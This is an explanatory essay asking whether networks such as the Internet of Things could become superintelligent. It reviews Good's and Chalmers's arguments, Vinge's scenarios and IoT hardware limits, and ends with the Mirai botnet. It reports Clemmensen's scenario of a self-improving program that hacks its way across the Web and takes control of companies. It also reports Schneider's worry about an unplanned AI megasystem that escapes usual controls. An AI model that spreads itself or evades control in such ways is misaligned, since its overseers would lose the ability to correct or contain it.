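# Can superintelligence emerge from ordinary networks such as the Internet of Things?

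## What would have to happen for a network to become superintelligent

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all intellectual work. Most discussion of how one might arise is about AI that a company or laboratory deliberately builds. A smaller body of writing, going back to the 1990s, is about networks: the Internet as a whole, the Internet of Things (everyday objects and machines with sensors, small processors and a network connection), fleets of self-driving cars and, most recently, large populations of AI programs that exchange messages. Could enough ordinary parts, joined together, become superintelligent, and by what steps?

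Sceptics usually answer that connected appliances and self-driving cars are the wrong sort of machine to become superintelligent, and that adding more of them would not help. The blog post *The Singularity Called* (2019) says of cars, "There will be no explosion in the capabilities of self-driving vehicles." It means an intelligence explosion, which many writers call "the singularity", in which machine intelligence grows rapidly because each system helps to build a better one. The post allows that self-driving vehicles may displace truck and taxi drivers. Its main reason for ruling out anything more dramatic is that a car learns from events on the road, which don't happen any faster when the car's computer gets faster.

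That reason is about speed. It doesn't establish whether cars or thermostats, even a billion of them, could improve themselves at all. Answering that question requires defining some terms.

A narrow system is one that people built or trained for one task or family of tasks. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, can only play Go. A general system can do many unrelated kinds of work, including work its makers did not prepare it for. Generalisation means performing well on cases or tasks that differ from those in training, and it comes in degrees. A driving system that handles an unfamiliar junction has generalised a little, but it would have to generalise far more to draft a contract as well.

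Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical structure inside a program, not a group of computers linked by cable or radio. Its weights are the learned numbers that determine what it does. Training is the search for good weights. A computer runs the neural network on examples or has it attempt a task, scores the result, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this a very large number of times. Inference is running the trained model to get an answer, which ordinarily leaves the weights unchanged. So a million devices running the same model learn nothing lasting from use unless someone collects the data they record and trains the model again. An AI agent is a model, usually a language model, that runs in a loop and uses tools to take actions such as searching files, running code or sending messages.

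### Good's argument, and where it starts

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The reasoning from there is short:

1. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity.
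2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore be better than any person at designing machines.
3. So it could design a machine better than the best that people can design. If people designed the ultraintelligent machine, that means a machine better than itself.
4. The same holds for the new machine, and for the one after that.

I. J. Good concluded that human intelligence would fall far behind that of machines, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

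Good's argument starts with a machine that already outdoes every human at every intellectual task. It describes what happens after that point, not how a less capable machine could reach it. Good also didn't expect the first such machine to appear without being designed, and he thought designing one required a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. For a network of household devices, how it could reach Good's starting point is nearly the whole question.

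The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished three levels: AI, at least as intelligent as an average human; AI+, more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and AI++, or superintelligence, as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Good's reasoning covers the step from AI+ to AI++. To get from AI to AI+, Chalmers argued, the builders need an "extendible method", a way of making AI that they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems.

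Many ways of producing intelligence fail this test. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at reproduction doesn't make the children more intelligent. Brain emulation, the simulation of a particular brain in a computer, also fails, because past a certain point a more accurate simulation only matches the original brain more closely. Chalmers thinks machine learning probably passes. Whoever reaches human level by training a system can probably improve the learning algorithm, or extend the training, and get a more intelligent system.

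Connecting more devices is an extendible method under Chalmers's definition only if it produces a more intelligent network. Adding devices is easy, but somebody would have to show that a network with ten times as many sensors is more intelligent as well as bigger.

Chalmers's argument needs only a self-amplifying capacity, meaning that a system with more of it is correspondingly better at creating systems that have it. The argument does not depend on there being a single quantity called intelligence. Most abilities are not self-amplifying, but Chalmers gives programming ability as an example of one that could be. If better programmers can write still better programmers, that ability can grow explosively, and whatever abilities go along with it will grow too.

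The process could in principle start with a system far less intelligent than a person, provided the system could improve itself or design a better successor, which could then do the same, and so on. Chalmers doubted that such systems exist, since humans are the clearest example of something able to amplify intelligence. Still, a sceptic must show that connected devices lack the ability to make better systems, not just that they are unintelligent.

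All of this depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He called it the most promising target for opponents.

The loop is now called recursive self-improvement. A system improves its own design or its successor's, and the improved system is better at making the next improvement. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) uses the term broadly to cover both an AI that reworks its own files and one that builds an entirely new AI, with any division of labour from people doing almost everything to AI doing all of it. In this sense, the loop can involve many people and systems, and a computer network can be part of it without being the thing that improves.

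### Three claims that sound alike

People who say that a network might become superintelligent can mean at least three things.

They may mean that the network becomes intelligent without anyone planning it. The novelist Vernor Vinge included this in his list of routes to the singularity, and Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.* describes it as the prospect of the Internet suddenly waking up. The technical word is emergence, which means that a group has an ability none of its parts has alone. Emergence is "spontaneous" when nobody designed the group to have the ability. On this claim, the parts can be unintelligent devices such as routers and light switches, because the intelligence comes from the way they connect.

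A claim that a network could become superintelligent may mean that the network would host an AI that people built. McKendrick (2018), in *Now, the Internet of Things Can be Made Self-Aware*, reported a modest proposal of this kind. Until then, McKendrick wrote, the Internet of Things had basically consisted of sensors and devices sending data to a more or less central place for processing. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed adding AI across the whole network. The headline's "self-aware" overstates this proposal, which does not amount to superintelligence. Any intelligence in the result comes from software that engineers put there, while the network supplies data and runs the software.

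Or they may mean that a network of already capable AI agents can do better than its best member working alone, which is called collective intelligence. Chalmers touches on a version of this when he suggests that emulated human brains, run on fast hardware or in large clusters, might create AI+ much sooner than people could without them. Each member of such a cluster would be as intelligent as a person even before it joined. In a present-day version, language-model agents would divide up a research project, with some writing code, others running experiments and others looking for mistakes.

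These claims need different evidence. A proof that linked routers and servers never develop a mind of their own, however many there are, would refute the claim that the Internet could wake up, but it would have no bearing on the other claims. Whether an engineer could split a trained model across those same machines and run it there depends on their memory, their processors and the speed of their connections. Whether a thousand good agents would outperform the best one among them depends on how well the work divides and on whether the agents catch each other's errors or copy them.

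The inference also fails in the other direction. If a team of agents solves a problem that none of them could solve alone, this is not evidence that thermostats might do the same, because the agents could already reason, write and program before they started. Many arguments about networks wrongly generalize from one kind of network to another. Some conclude that no network could become superintelligent because appliances are simple, while others conclude that the Internet might become superintelligent because a group of agents did something impressive.

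Some cases are mixed. People may build agents and connect them for one purpose, then find that the group has an ability nobody planned for it. That would be spontaneous emergence among capable members. It would then be useful to ask how much of the ability the members already had and how much came from their connection.

### Four conditions for an explosion

Good's argument, with Chalmers's repairs, implies that a network, or any other system, needs four things before an intelligence explosion can begin in it: the ability to do AI research, the means to change its own design or build a successor, a test of whether a change is an improvement, and enough computing power with fast enough communication between its parts.

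The requirement that a network be good at AI research follows from Good's premise that designing machines is an intellectual activity. Sceptics accept that this ability is what matters. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thinks human-level AI is much further off than many pundits suppose, defines the singularity by the arrival of an AI that is better at AI research than people are. *The Singularity Called* argues that ordinary machine learning does not lead to such an AI. It says computers are very good at finding the best values for a set of parameters once a person has structured the problem, as AlphaGo's developers did for Go. According to the post, structuring the problem is a different kind of work, and computers had no capability for it at all as of early 2019.

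That verdict now looks outdated. Ord lists cases in which AI has already taken over part of AI research, including finding a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helping to write the code for new AI systems, and running experiments to improve AI systems step by step. The matrix result fits the older description, since people had set up the problem, but writing code and running experiments fit it much less well. Although these examples are minor and partial, as Ord says, they show that AI can have part of the relevant ability. They also come from systems that people developed with some trouble and expense, and none is a by-product of connecting devices.

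Self-improvement requires means as well as ability. A brilliant machine researcher could not improve itself or train a successor if it had no access to its own code or weights and no computers to train on. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a sceptical paper, holds that no AI architecture has ever shown sustained, open-ended and autonomous self-improvement. Even where researchers let programs evolve, the paper points out, people still choose the range of designs the process may try, how it produces variants and the score it uses to select among them. This is a strong objection to the idea of a machine improving itself alone, but a weaker one to the loop in Ord's broad sense, where people may go on making those choices while AI does a growing share of everything else.

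The score is a separate condition. Most changes to a working system make it worse, so a process with no way to measure improvement will drift or break. In Go, the test is easy to run and conclusive because two versions of the program play each other and one wins. *The Singularity Called* presents driving as the opposite case. Sensors give incomplete and faulty information, most miles contain nothing new, and a car that computed twice as fast would not learn twice as fast. The post concludes that the chances of a singularity are "nil" so long as general intelligence depends on feedback from the world.

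This goes too far, because the argument shows that learning from the physical world has a speed limit but leaves open that purely formal skills, those a computer can practise without interacting with anything outside itself, might improve explosively. Much of programming is formal in this sense, since a computer can run a program and check the output in seconds, and programming is the ability Chalmers proposed as self-amplifying. AI research as a whole is only partly formal. A researcher can score a new model on test problems fairly quickly, but finding out whether a higher score means better performance on real, messy work takes longer.

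The last condition is that the network's hardware, including its connections, must be fast enough for the job. Engineers measure computing work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. They give the size of a training run as total FLOP and the speed of a chip as FLOP per second. Millions of small processors may together perform an enormous number of FLOP and still be useless for a job that requires them to exchange results constantly over slow connections. Clever software does not remove this limit. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) used a mathematical model of a reasoning agent to argue that self-modification alone can improve an agent's predictions only within important limits. If so, part of any large gain has to come from outside the program, for instance from more data or better hardware. Communication also affects how long each cycle of improvement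 takes, which Ord calls the generation time and finds to be decisive for how explosive the growth can become.

An explosion requires all four conditions, but meeting them doesn't guarantee one, because the proportionality thesis might fail and the gains might shrink with each round. The conditions apply to the loop as a whole, so in a team of agents, one member can propose designs while another tests them, on machines that belong to neither. An explosion is only one way to reach superintelligence. People might conceivably build a superintelligence by slow, ordinary research and then run it on a network that meets none of the conditions by itself.

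### A connected thermostat

SitePoint's *Should We Be Scared of an Intelligent Internet of Things?* describes a learning thermostat that detects when the owner is at home and adjusts the temperature to suit. Such a system is useful but narrow.

A smart thermostat has no ability in AI research, or in anything besides heating. It can change itself a little by revising its estimate of when the owner gets home, but this only alters a few numbers in a program that stays the same. Any better program comes from the manufacturer. The thermostat can test its temperature settings, since an owner who keeps turning the dial is evidence of a bad one, but this test could not rank two thermostat designs, let alone two AI designs. The device needs only enough computing power to read a sensor and switch a boiler.

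Connecting a million thermostats would combine their computing power, at least on paper, and their data. A manufacturer who pooled the records could probably train a better model of when people come home and how fast houses cool. But this would not give the network any ability to do AI research, because the individual thermostats have none and the pooled records are about heating. In Chalmers's terms, skill at heating houses is not self-amplifying, because a thermostat twice as good at it is no better at making thermostats.

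The conclusion changes only if somebody adds something to the network. If the manufacturer installed a capable AI model, ran it across the million devices and let it rewrite their software, the model, rather than the network, might meet several of the missing conditions, and people would have trained that model elsewhere. It would still be unclear whether thermostats have the memory, processing speed and connections to run it.

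## The idea that the Internet could wake up

In its boldest form, the idea that the Internet could wake up is that the network itself would begin to think once it passed a certain size or density of connections, without anybody installing a capable AI on it. Few of the writers associated with the idea have held it in that form. Most count people as part of the network or expect somebody to write the software that does the thinking.

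Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four ways in which technology might produce an intelligence greater than human. One was that large computer networks "(and their associated users)" might wake up as a superhumanly intelligent entity. The others were that computers might become awake and superhumanly intelligent, that interfaces might tie people to computers so closely that the users counted as superhuman, and that biologists might improve the brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if the breakthrough came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

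Vinge's idea depends mostly on the users in that parenthesis, who give the network millions of intelligent members from the start. He treated networks as a form of intelligence amplification, meaning technology that makes people more capable, and contrasted it with AI. He thought amplification was probably the easier road, because humans already have the abilities that AI researchers struggle to build. In his view, the Internet, as a tool combining people and machines, was progressing faster than anything else on his list of projects and might reach the singularity first. His example was Usenet, a worldwide set of discussion groups. He thought the computer systems of the day would break under their own complexity without the help that administrators got from its "group mind".

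The 1993 paper also describes how the singularity would look if networking had already spread into ubiquitous embedded systems (small computers built into other objects). Vinge wrote that it might seem as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened. Just before that, he imagines researchers who are only adjusting some parameters and get far more than they expected. The embedded systems would spread the effect and make it visible. The passage is easy to misread as saying that they would also cause it, but nothing in it suggests this.

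### Digital Gaia

Vinge later treated the devices as a separate route to superintelligence. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) asked what would happen if the Internet attained life and intelligence, and what would happen if "fine-grained distributed systems", meaning vast numbers of tiny networked computers, succeeded. *Signs of the Singularity*, his 2008 essay for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, names both possibilities. In the "Internet Scenario", humanity and its networks, computers and databases together become effective enough to count as a superhuman being. In the "Digital Gaia Scenario", the network of embedded microprocessors becomes effective enough to count as one.

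Digital Gaia is the only one of these scenarios whose definition doesn't rely on human intelligence. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, describes a network of sensors, logic and effectors (parts that act on the world, such as motors and valves) so widespread that it is embedded "in ourselves and all our artifacts". People would still carry some of the processors around.

In the 2008 essay, Vinge thought that humanity and its networks could become a superhuman being while people still argued about whether anything had happened. He expected Digital Gaia to be harder to deny, because the everyday world would become palpably strange and Gaia's intelligence would be nothing like a human one.

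In notes for a 2010 talk, Vinge called Digital Gaia a "clearcut, credible path" to the singularity. He supported this with only a definition and two novels by Karl Schroeder, in one of which dust motes evolve an aircraft on request. The notes don't explain how processors in walls and clothing would come to reason, or what would make them better at it. Vinge was a computer scientist who had thought about the subject for decades, so his judgement carries some weight, but he gave no argument that others could check. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes him as saying that a sudden takeoff would probably result from "intentional research" rather than an accident, when one of a group's experiments finally worked. He expected it to transform the world within hours.

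Counting people as part of the network makes the Internet Scenario easier to believe but less remarkable. A network that includes its users already includes nearly every living AI researcher, along with their computers and tests. It therefore meets all four conditions for an intelligence explosion, at least roughly, but only because AI researchers meet them. It is also hard to say what would count as superhuman. In 1993 Vinge thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test, yet nobody called such people superintelligent. By 2010 he had pointed out that the network can include only a few billion people, however good the connections are, while its machines have much more room to grow. If the growth has to come from the machines, the scenario still needs an explanation of how they become intelligent.

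### The global brain

Francis Heylighen, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, has tried to explain how the Internet could wake up. He is a leading theorist of the "global brain", the idea that people and their technology are becoming a single information-processing system that serves as the planet's brain. Peter Russell coined the phrase in 1982, and the World Wide Web later made the comparison more specific. Web pages correspond to neurons, and hyperlinks to synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects another.

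Synapses in a brain change with use, but a link on the early Web stayed as written no matter how many readers followed it. In 1996 Heylighen and Johan Bollen proposed algorithms to make the Web learn from its users by strengthening the links they follow. Suppose that readers of a page about sea ice keep moving on to a page about ocean currents. The link between the two pages becomes more prominent, so later readers find it sooner. If many of them then go on to a third page, the system can offer a direct link from the first page to the third. The software doesn't have to understand the pages, because it relies on the connections that readers make.

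The Web also gives its users a shared memory, since anyone can read what strangers have worked out and written down. It allows a finer division of labour too, because a problem can reach whoever is best placed to solve it. Heylighen expects such processes to produce a metasystem transition, in which separate systems become parts of a coordinated whole that is far more capable than they are. No central authority would design or command the whole, although people would have to write the algorithms that help it organise itself. This proposal comes closest to predicting an unplanned mind among those with a definite mechanism, but it depends on human minds throughout.

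The mechanism is sound within limits. Search engines and recommendation systems that learn from clicks work on a similar principle, and they are very useful. But a record of what readers chose mainly helps predict what other readers will choose. It does not produce new answers, which must come either from people connected to the network or from added software capable of producing them.

Some global-brain theorists would reject this standard. *Open Ended Intelligence* (Weinbaum and Veitas, 2015), a paper from the Global Brain Institute in Brussels, criticises the usual definition of intelligence as an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, because this definition assumes that an agent with goals already exists. The paper argues that intelligence should also include the earlier process in which interacting elements organise themselves into agents and goals take shape. That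 process is reasonable to study, and it may be part of how a child develops. But a network could be intelligent in this sense and still be hopeless at proving theorems or writing programs, which is the kind of work a superintelligence must do well.

Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who founded a discussion group on the global brain with Heylighen, wanted to build a mind on the Internet. In passages reproduced on organism.earth, he imagines an advanced AI system running across tens of thousands of organisations' internal networks and tens of millions of home computers. The system would be intelligent in its own right and would also draw people's questions and answers into its thinking. Goertzel held that the Internet already had enough computing power, and that the technical community lacked only an understanding of how a "network of mind" emerges from a network of computers.

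Goertzel writes about emergence and self-organisation much as Heylighen does, but in Goertzel's plan the Internet would only host the AI. The home computers would think because they were running AI software, which somebody would have to write first.

A recent version adds language models and the Internet of Things. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, argues from four premises:

1. AI keeps improving until at least one system is "hyperintelligent". This category includes superintelligence, but also "savant" systems that far exceed people in some respects and have serious deficits in others.
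2. At least one such system has an integrated, worldwide presence on the Internet, includes or cooperates with the leading apps and search engines, and adapts as a whole.
3. People become nodes in that system, both sending and receiving information, through phones, wearable computers or brain implants.
4. If all of this happens, the connected people are part of a global brain.

Schneider thinks the first and third premises are already true, the first because today's language models are savants. The second is harder to judge because a global brain could have hidden capacities, but she expects it to become true within five to ten years if current trends continue.

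The conclusion is that users would be part of a larger system. It doesn't follow that the system would be superintelligent, since a savant would satisfy every premise. The machine intelligence in the argument comes from AI that companies have built, though its combination into a larger system may be unplanned. Schneider worries that separately owned AI services could organise themselves into a "megasystem" that nobody designed and that the usual methods for controlling an AI would miss. Other writers call a similar possibility patchwork AGI. But she describes the present Internet as a hodgepodge of fairly unintegrated programs.

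### Why more switches are not enough

The strongest version of this idea, in which the wires and switches wake up by themselves, has more critics than defenders. Broderick (2001), in *Excerpts from The Spike*, writes that the world telephone network "will never 'wake up' when it hits some critical density", despite its billions of switches. Broderick makes this remark in an account of a 1995 talk by Vinge, and immediately adds that AI programs on very fast machines might wake up.

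Broderick doesn't argue the point. An obvious reply is that a single neuron isn't intelligent either, but enough neurons together can think, so enough switches might too. According to the science writer John Horgan in *The Consciousness Conundrum* (2008), a healthy adult brain has about 100 billion neurons, some of them linked to as many as 100,000 others.

The best answer is that brains and the Internet got their connections in different ways. Natural selection kept the nervous systems of animals that found food, avoided predators and coped with each other. Learning then strengthens some connections and weakens others during each animal's life. Engineers built the Internet to deliver data, and they judge it by whether the data arrives quickly and intact. Computers split messages into packets, and each router reads a packet's address and sends it on towards its destination. A neuron combines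 many incoming signals into a new one, whereas a router has to pass on each packet's contents unchanged. Adding a million routers therefore produces a network that delivers packets to more places.

The Internet does adapt without human intervention. Routers can find a way around a broken cable, and computers can send data more slowly when a line is congested. But success is still measured by delivery, so these adjustments improve only how well the network delivers data.

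The argument from purpose is not a proof, because general ability can be a by-product of selection for something else. Evolution didn't select for algebra or programming, yet humans can do both. But staying alive among other animals makes very varied demands and rewards an ability to handle the unexpected, whereas fairly simple rules are enough for forwarding packets. Even Weinbaum and Veitas, who are very sympathetic to the idea of intelligent networks, insist that some evolutionary process has to produce intelligent agents.

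The little observational evidence available supports the same conclusion. In *I Am a Robot* (2008), Rodney Brooks mentions the possibility that some general AI already existed unnoticed on Google's servers, which he took to be probably the largest computer network on the planet. At a conference in 2007, he asked Peter Norvig, a senior scientist at Google, whether anyone there had noticed unexpected emergent properties in the network. Norvig said they had not. This is weak evidence, because it is one informal answer from long ago and there is no sign that anybody had searched systematically. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Broderick cites, observed more broadly that computers had been joining the Internet for years without any conspicuous takeoff. Many more have joined since then. Somebody who believes in a critical density can always say that it has not been reached yet, so no observation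 could count against the idea until they say what the density is and why it matters.

### The missing ingredient

Hanson was replying to Dan Clemmensen, a systems expert whose predictions Broderick reports at length. Clemmensen thought the Internet might come to resemble water that stays liquid below its freezing point until a single seed crystal turns it to ice. For the Internet, the seed might be one piece of software, such as a decision-support program or a knowledge database.

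In Clemmensen's scenario, a student working late connects a decision-support program to a knowledge base and a graphical display, and uses the combination to improve the program. The improved version improves the operating system, and then the student's hacking tools. The student takes over the other computers in the dormitory, rewrites the program to run across all of them, and moves on to the campus and then the Web. By six in the morning the program is running everywhere, and by the close of trading the student controls several companies on the New York Stock Exchange.

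Clemmensen predicted that an Internet-based superintelligence would arrive before 1 May 2006. The date was badly wrong, but his scenario does include recursive self-improvement. He defined intelligence here as the quality that lets an entity design and implement better computer hardware and software, which is the self-amplifying ability that Chalmers's argument needs. The scenario depends on its first step, in which a student's program turns out to be good enough at programming to keep improving itself. The Internet then supplies more computers. Broderick notes that the result looks less like a superintelligent machine than like an ordinary person with a powerful tool, and that the firewalls protecting many computers would get in the way.

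The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a more careful version of this idea in chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He asks whether the Internet could become "something more like a virtual skull" housing a unified superintellect, rather than remain the backbone of a loosely integrated collective one. He finds this at least conceivable. A web-based cognitive system might have abundant computing power and everything else it needed for explosive growth "save for one crucial ingredient", and might suddenly become superintelligent when that ingredient arrived.

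The scenario in Bostrom's passage would not require absurd luck, even though engineers have found machine intelligence hard to produce on purpose. It begins with a cognitive system that lacks one component, not with a collection of routers, and such a system would take a great deal of earlier work to build. *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, describes networks of people gradually growing more capable through innovations such as better communication, incentives and ways of pooling information, a process it considers already under way. The final addition might surprise the person who made it, but other people would have spent years on the work that made its effect possible.

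The scenario still requires some coincidence, because the crucial ingredient has to come last. This is less strange than it sounds, because companies add computers and data to the Internet for commercial reasons, whether or not anyone knows how to make a mind out of them. Plenty of both would already be there if the discovery came late. Developers have already used the Web's shared memory in a similar way. As Schneider notes, they trained language models on immense amounts of text from websites and books, and most of the people who wrote that text had no such use in mind.

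But the claim then depends almost entirely on the ingredient. If it is a general learning algorithm, or a program that can do AI research, the natural description is that somebody invented a powerful AI and it spread through the Internet. The Internet's resources would affect how quickly and how far it grew. Treder (2008) makes a similar point in *Vinge's Singularity* about a hypothetical network of supercomputers the size of sand grains, which might provide all the hardware that superintelligence requires but would still leave the question of software unanswered.

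Bostrom's other possibility, a loosely integrated collective that includes people, avoids this problem but raises an older doubt about whether organisations can become much more intelligent than they already are. One reader expressed that doubt in the discussion under *SRG 4*. Another replied that there is no upper limit to the intelligence of a team of people with better and better AI, and a third observed that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI.

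### Consciousness is a separate question

"Waking up" suggests consciousness as well as intelligence, and people who discuss the Internet often conflate the two. Weinbaum and Veitas describe a popular belief that the Internet will "awaken" as a conscious, superintelligent entity, and add that some people think this is already happening. Consciousness here means having subjective experiences. A system could have these without being able to solve hard problems, or the reverse.

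One theory of consciousness, integrated information theory, is specific enough to apply to a network. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi explain it in *Can Machines Be Conscious?* (2008). According to the theory, a system is conscious to the degree that it generates information as a whole beyond what its parts generate independently. Φ (phi) is the amount of this additional information, measured in bits.

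Their example is the sensor chip of a one-megapixel digital camera. If each of its million light detectors can be on or off, the chip can register 2 to the power of 1,000,000 different patterns. But the detectors don't affect one another, so cutting the chip into a million pieces would lose nothing, and its Φ is zero. A brain is different because its parts constantly influence one another. Simulations led Tononi to think that Φ is high in networks whose elements are specialised and have many pathways for interaction, and low in systems made of small, nearly independent modules.

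The theory, which not everyone accepts, doesn't rule out a conscious Internet, because it treats consciousness as a matter of degree and attributes some to any physical system that integrates some information. Nobody can calculate Φ for the Internet, since Tononi says that it can be measured only for very simple systems. But a laptop disconnected from the network goes on working much as before, and so does the rest of the network. On the 2008 version of the theory, that kind of independence points to a low Φ for the whole, although the value could rise if the machines came to depend on each other more closely.

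Even if the theory is right and the Internet has a high Φ, we could not infer from this whether the Internet could design a machine or prove a theorem. Koch and Tononi argue that consciousness does not require language, working memory, self-reflection or any interaction with the world, and a system without those would be bad at research. By the theory's measure, a single light detector that can only tell light from dark has a Φ of one bit, and so a trace of experience.

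Ability can't be inferred from a low Φ either. In Tononi's account, the cerebellum, a structure at the base of the brain, is a powerful computer but contributes little or nothing to consciousness because it is too modular. Koch's position also shows that consciousness and ability are separate questions. He thinks people will eventually build conscious machines, yet Horgan reports that Koch shares the scepticism of another neuroscientist, Wolf Singer, who calls an imminent singularity science fiction.

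## The Internet of Things: what connected devices can hold and run

Vinge's Digital Gaia was a network of small processors embedded in everyday objects. A very large network of that kind now exists. The market-research firm IoT Analytics (2026) estimated that 21.1 billion devices were connected at the end of 2025, 13% more than a year earlier. *Global IoT connections will grow from 21 billion in 2025* (2026), by the rival firm Transforma Insights, forecasts 48 billion in 2035. Both firms sell such forecasts and neither can inspect every device, but their figures for 2025 agree closely.

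Almost 60% of the devices are consumer products. Transforma Insights expects that by 2035 the two biggest groups will be stock-keeping devices (mostly electronic price labels on shop shelves) and audio-visual equipment such as televisions and smart speakers. About four in five devices use a short-range link such as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so they usually reach the Internet through a nearby router, hub or phone.

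### What is inside a device

Many of these products run on a microcontroller, a single cheap chip that combines a processor with a little memory. Working memory (RAM) holds the data the program is using, and flash memory keeps the program and its fixed data when the power is off. *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of AI on such chips, reports that they typically have between a few kilobytes and several hundred kilobytes of working memory, and often less than one megabyte of flash.

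One popular board for this work, the Arduino Nano 33 BLE Sense, has 256 KB of working memory, 1 MB of flash and a 64 MHz processor, according to *Consolidating TinyML Lifecycle with Large Language Models* (2025). The cheapest chips have much less. *From Compression to Deployment* (2026) describes one, still in production, with 512 bytes of working memory. It has no circuit for multiplication, which makes up most of a neural network's computation, so its software has to build each product from simpler operations.

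Routers, cameras and televisions have more memory than this. But IoT Analytics estimates that in December 2025, less than 1% of all connected devices had a dedicated AI accelerator, a processor designed for the arithmetic of neural networks.

A microcontroller can still run a useful neural network if the job is small enough. A common example is keyword spotting, which means recognising a few set words, such as the phrase that wakes a smart speaker. *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (2026) measured three sizes of one keyword-spotting model on two boards. The smallest needed 76 to 116 KB of working memory, depending on the board, and the largest needed 215 to 254 KB, which can nearly fill the Arduino's memory.

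### Where the learning happens

The dominant approach has historically been to train a model on larger computers and then install it on the device only to make predictions, according to *What changes after deployment?* (Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues, 2026). The paper surveys about 70 attempts to make models learn on the device instead. Learning needs more working memory than prediction because the chip must hold the adjustable weights, the incoming data, the intermediate results and a store of recent examples all at once.

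A connected device takes a sensor reading and sends it through the home router to a server, which stores or analyses it and returns an instruction. *TORCHLIGHT* (2025), a study of IoT security, describes the usual system as a device, a controller such as a phone, and a cloud server that weaker devices often depend on for processing as well as storage. A phone on the same home network can also command the device directly, and some "cloudless" products let their owners connect from elsewhere without going through a server.

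*Long-Term Risks of IoT Devices* (2026) traces these connections for a smart fridge. The fridge connects to its maker's cloud service, which may exchange data with another company's service, such as a voice assistant. Two appliances in the same kitchen might therefore share information only through two companies' data centres. In a product like this, the device is mainly a terminal, and any software that learns from many households' readings runs on the company's computers.

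The power to change the software also lies mostly outside the device. Manufacturers write the updates, and many Internet providers configure and manage their customers' routers remotely. Owners seldom change the software themselves. The security researcher Elie Bursztein writes in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* that people "set and forget" these products, and recommends that manufacturers make automatic updates compulsory.

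Some training does happen on the device itself. Among the systems that Pavan and colleagues surveyed, one learns gestures from scratch in 8 KB of memory, another keeps correcting a pressure sensor as its readings drift, and others learn a wake word that the user has chosen. A more ambitious group is designed to learn new categories without losing the old ones, such as a headset that reads brain signals and gradually learns to recognise more of its wearer's commands. All of these systems adapt a device to a person or place within a job that its designers chose. Pavan and colleagues also note that if conditions don't change after installation, learning on the device has no advantage over collecting more examples and retraining elsewhere.

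### Running a large model on small chips

A network of devices this small could still, in principle, hold a very large model between them. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that somebody wants to run a language model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, on microcontrollers with 256 KB of working memory, and that each chip gives up all of that memory to the weights:

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 256,000 bytes per device ≈ 3.9 million devices

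So one copy needs about four million devices. Storing the weights in flash instead, at 1 MB per device, would reduce this to about a million, if nothing else needed the space. If all 21 billion connected devices had 256 KB to spare, which many don't, they could store more than 5,000 copies.

Storage is therefore not the main obstacle. The trouble comes when the model has to produce something. A language model passes its calculations through a series of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. Suppose the model has 60 layers, each spread over about 65,000 devices, and that it takes 50 milliseconds to get a result from one group of devices to the next across the Internet:

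60 layers × 0.05 seconds = 3 seconds per word

The model also writes one word at a time, because each new word depends on those already written. A 500-word answer would take 25 minutes. An AI research agent that wrote 100,000 words of reasoning and code during an experiment would need about three and a half days for the writing alone. The real times would be longer, because the 65,000 devices holding a layer would have to combine their partial results before passing anything on.

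Faster chips would hardly help, because each device does only about 256,000 multiplications per word, one for each weight it holds. At one multiplication per clock cycle, the Arduino's processor would finish in 4 milliseconds and then wait for the network.

Adding more devices wouldn't make each answer faster either. Another four million could hold a second copy of the model and answer a second person's question at the same time, but this would only increase the number of words the network produces per hour. Dividing a layer among more devices would shorten the 4 milliseconds of arithmetic but not the 50 milliseconds of travel time, and there would be more partial results to collect.

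Running a model across several machines works better when data makes fewer or shorter trips between them, which means putting many layers on each machine and placing the machines close together. Taken far enough, these changes turn the network into a data centre. For training, engineers have found ways to exchange data less often. Distance matters much less for work that splits into independent pieces, and in one well-documented case hundreds of thousands of household devices did such work.

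### The Mirai botnet

Mirai was a botnet, a group of devices that somebody controls remotely without their owners' permission. It appeared in August 2016 and consisted mainly of routers, security cameras and digital video recorders. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April et al., 2017), the main measurement study, followed it for seven months. Mirai at first held steady at 200,000 to 300,000 devices, peaked briefly at 600,000 in late November and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

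Central command servers sent the devices instructions on what to attack and how. The devices then carried out distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines send traffic to one target until it can't serve its real users. Antonakakis and colleagues identified 15,194 attacks in about five months. In October 2016, one of them hit Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites by name, and people could not reach Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Twitter and many other sites. Bursztein, who worked on the study, thinks the attackers were aiming at gaming platforms and the famous sites were collateral damage.

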